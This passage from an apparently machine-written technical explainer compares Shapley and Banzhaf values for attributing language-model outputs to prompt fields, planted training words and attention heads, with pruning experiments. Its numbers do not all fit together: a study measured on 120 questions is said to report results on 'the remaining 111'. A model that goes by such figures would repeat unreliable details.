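For prompts with only a few parts, comparing Shapley and Banzhaf values would take almost no computation. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) calculates exact Banzhaf values for four fields of a prompt, using the log-probability of each possible numerical answer as v. Four fields have 16 coalitions, and the values of v for these coalitions also determine the Shapley values.

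Planted words offer a clearer test, because the researcher knows how they should affect the answer. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) adds five invented words to a model's training data. One decides an answer alone, two are interchangeable, and two decide an answer only together. The pairwise Shapley interaction index identified these roles with an F1 score of 0.90. The study gives no Banzhaf result, but the Banzhaf interaction index equals the Shapley one for a pair that interacts with nothing else. A harder test would use planted groups of three or more words, where the two indices can differ.

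### Attention heads

The features can also be parts of the model itself, such as its attention heads, which determine how information moves between tokens. A researcher leaves a head out of a coalition by setting its output to zero. *Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) uses Shapley values to find heads that reduce a multilingual model's performance in a particular language.

Butler and colleagues studied three groups of 96 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from its early, middle and late layers. They defined v(S) as the model's accuracy on 120 history questions with only the heads in S active within the group, and measured it for 5,000 random sets. They used the fitted surrogates to decide which heads to remove. On the remaining 111 questions, the models pruned with interaction terms were more accurate than those pruned with LASSO scores or by picking the best of 5,000 random sets. Interactions were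 stronger in the later layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer.

That experiment compares interactions with a sparse Banzhaf-like score, not with Shapley values. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) uses a Shapley-based score to prune heads in three small language models, but the formula leaves out groups larger than pairs. It gives each head its own dividend plus half the dividend of every pair it belongs to. Banzhaf's rule also gives each member of a pair half, so leaving out larger groups there produces exactly the same score.
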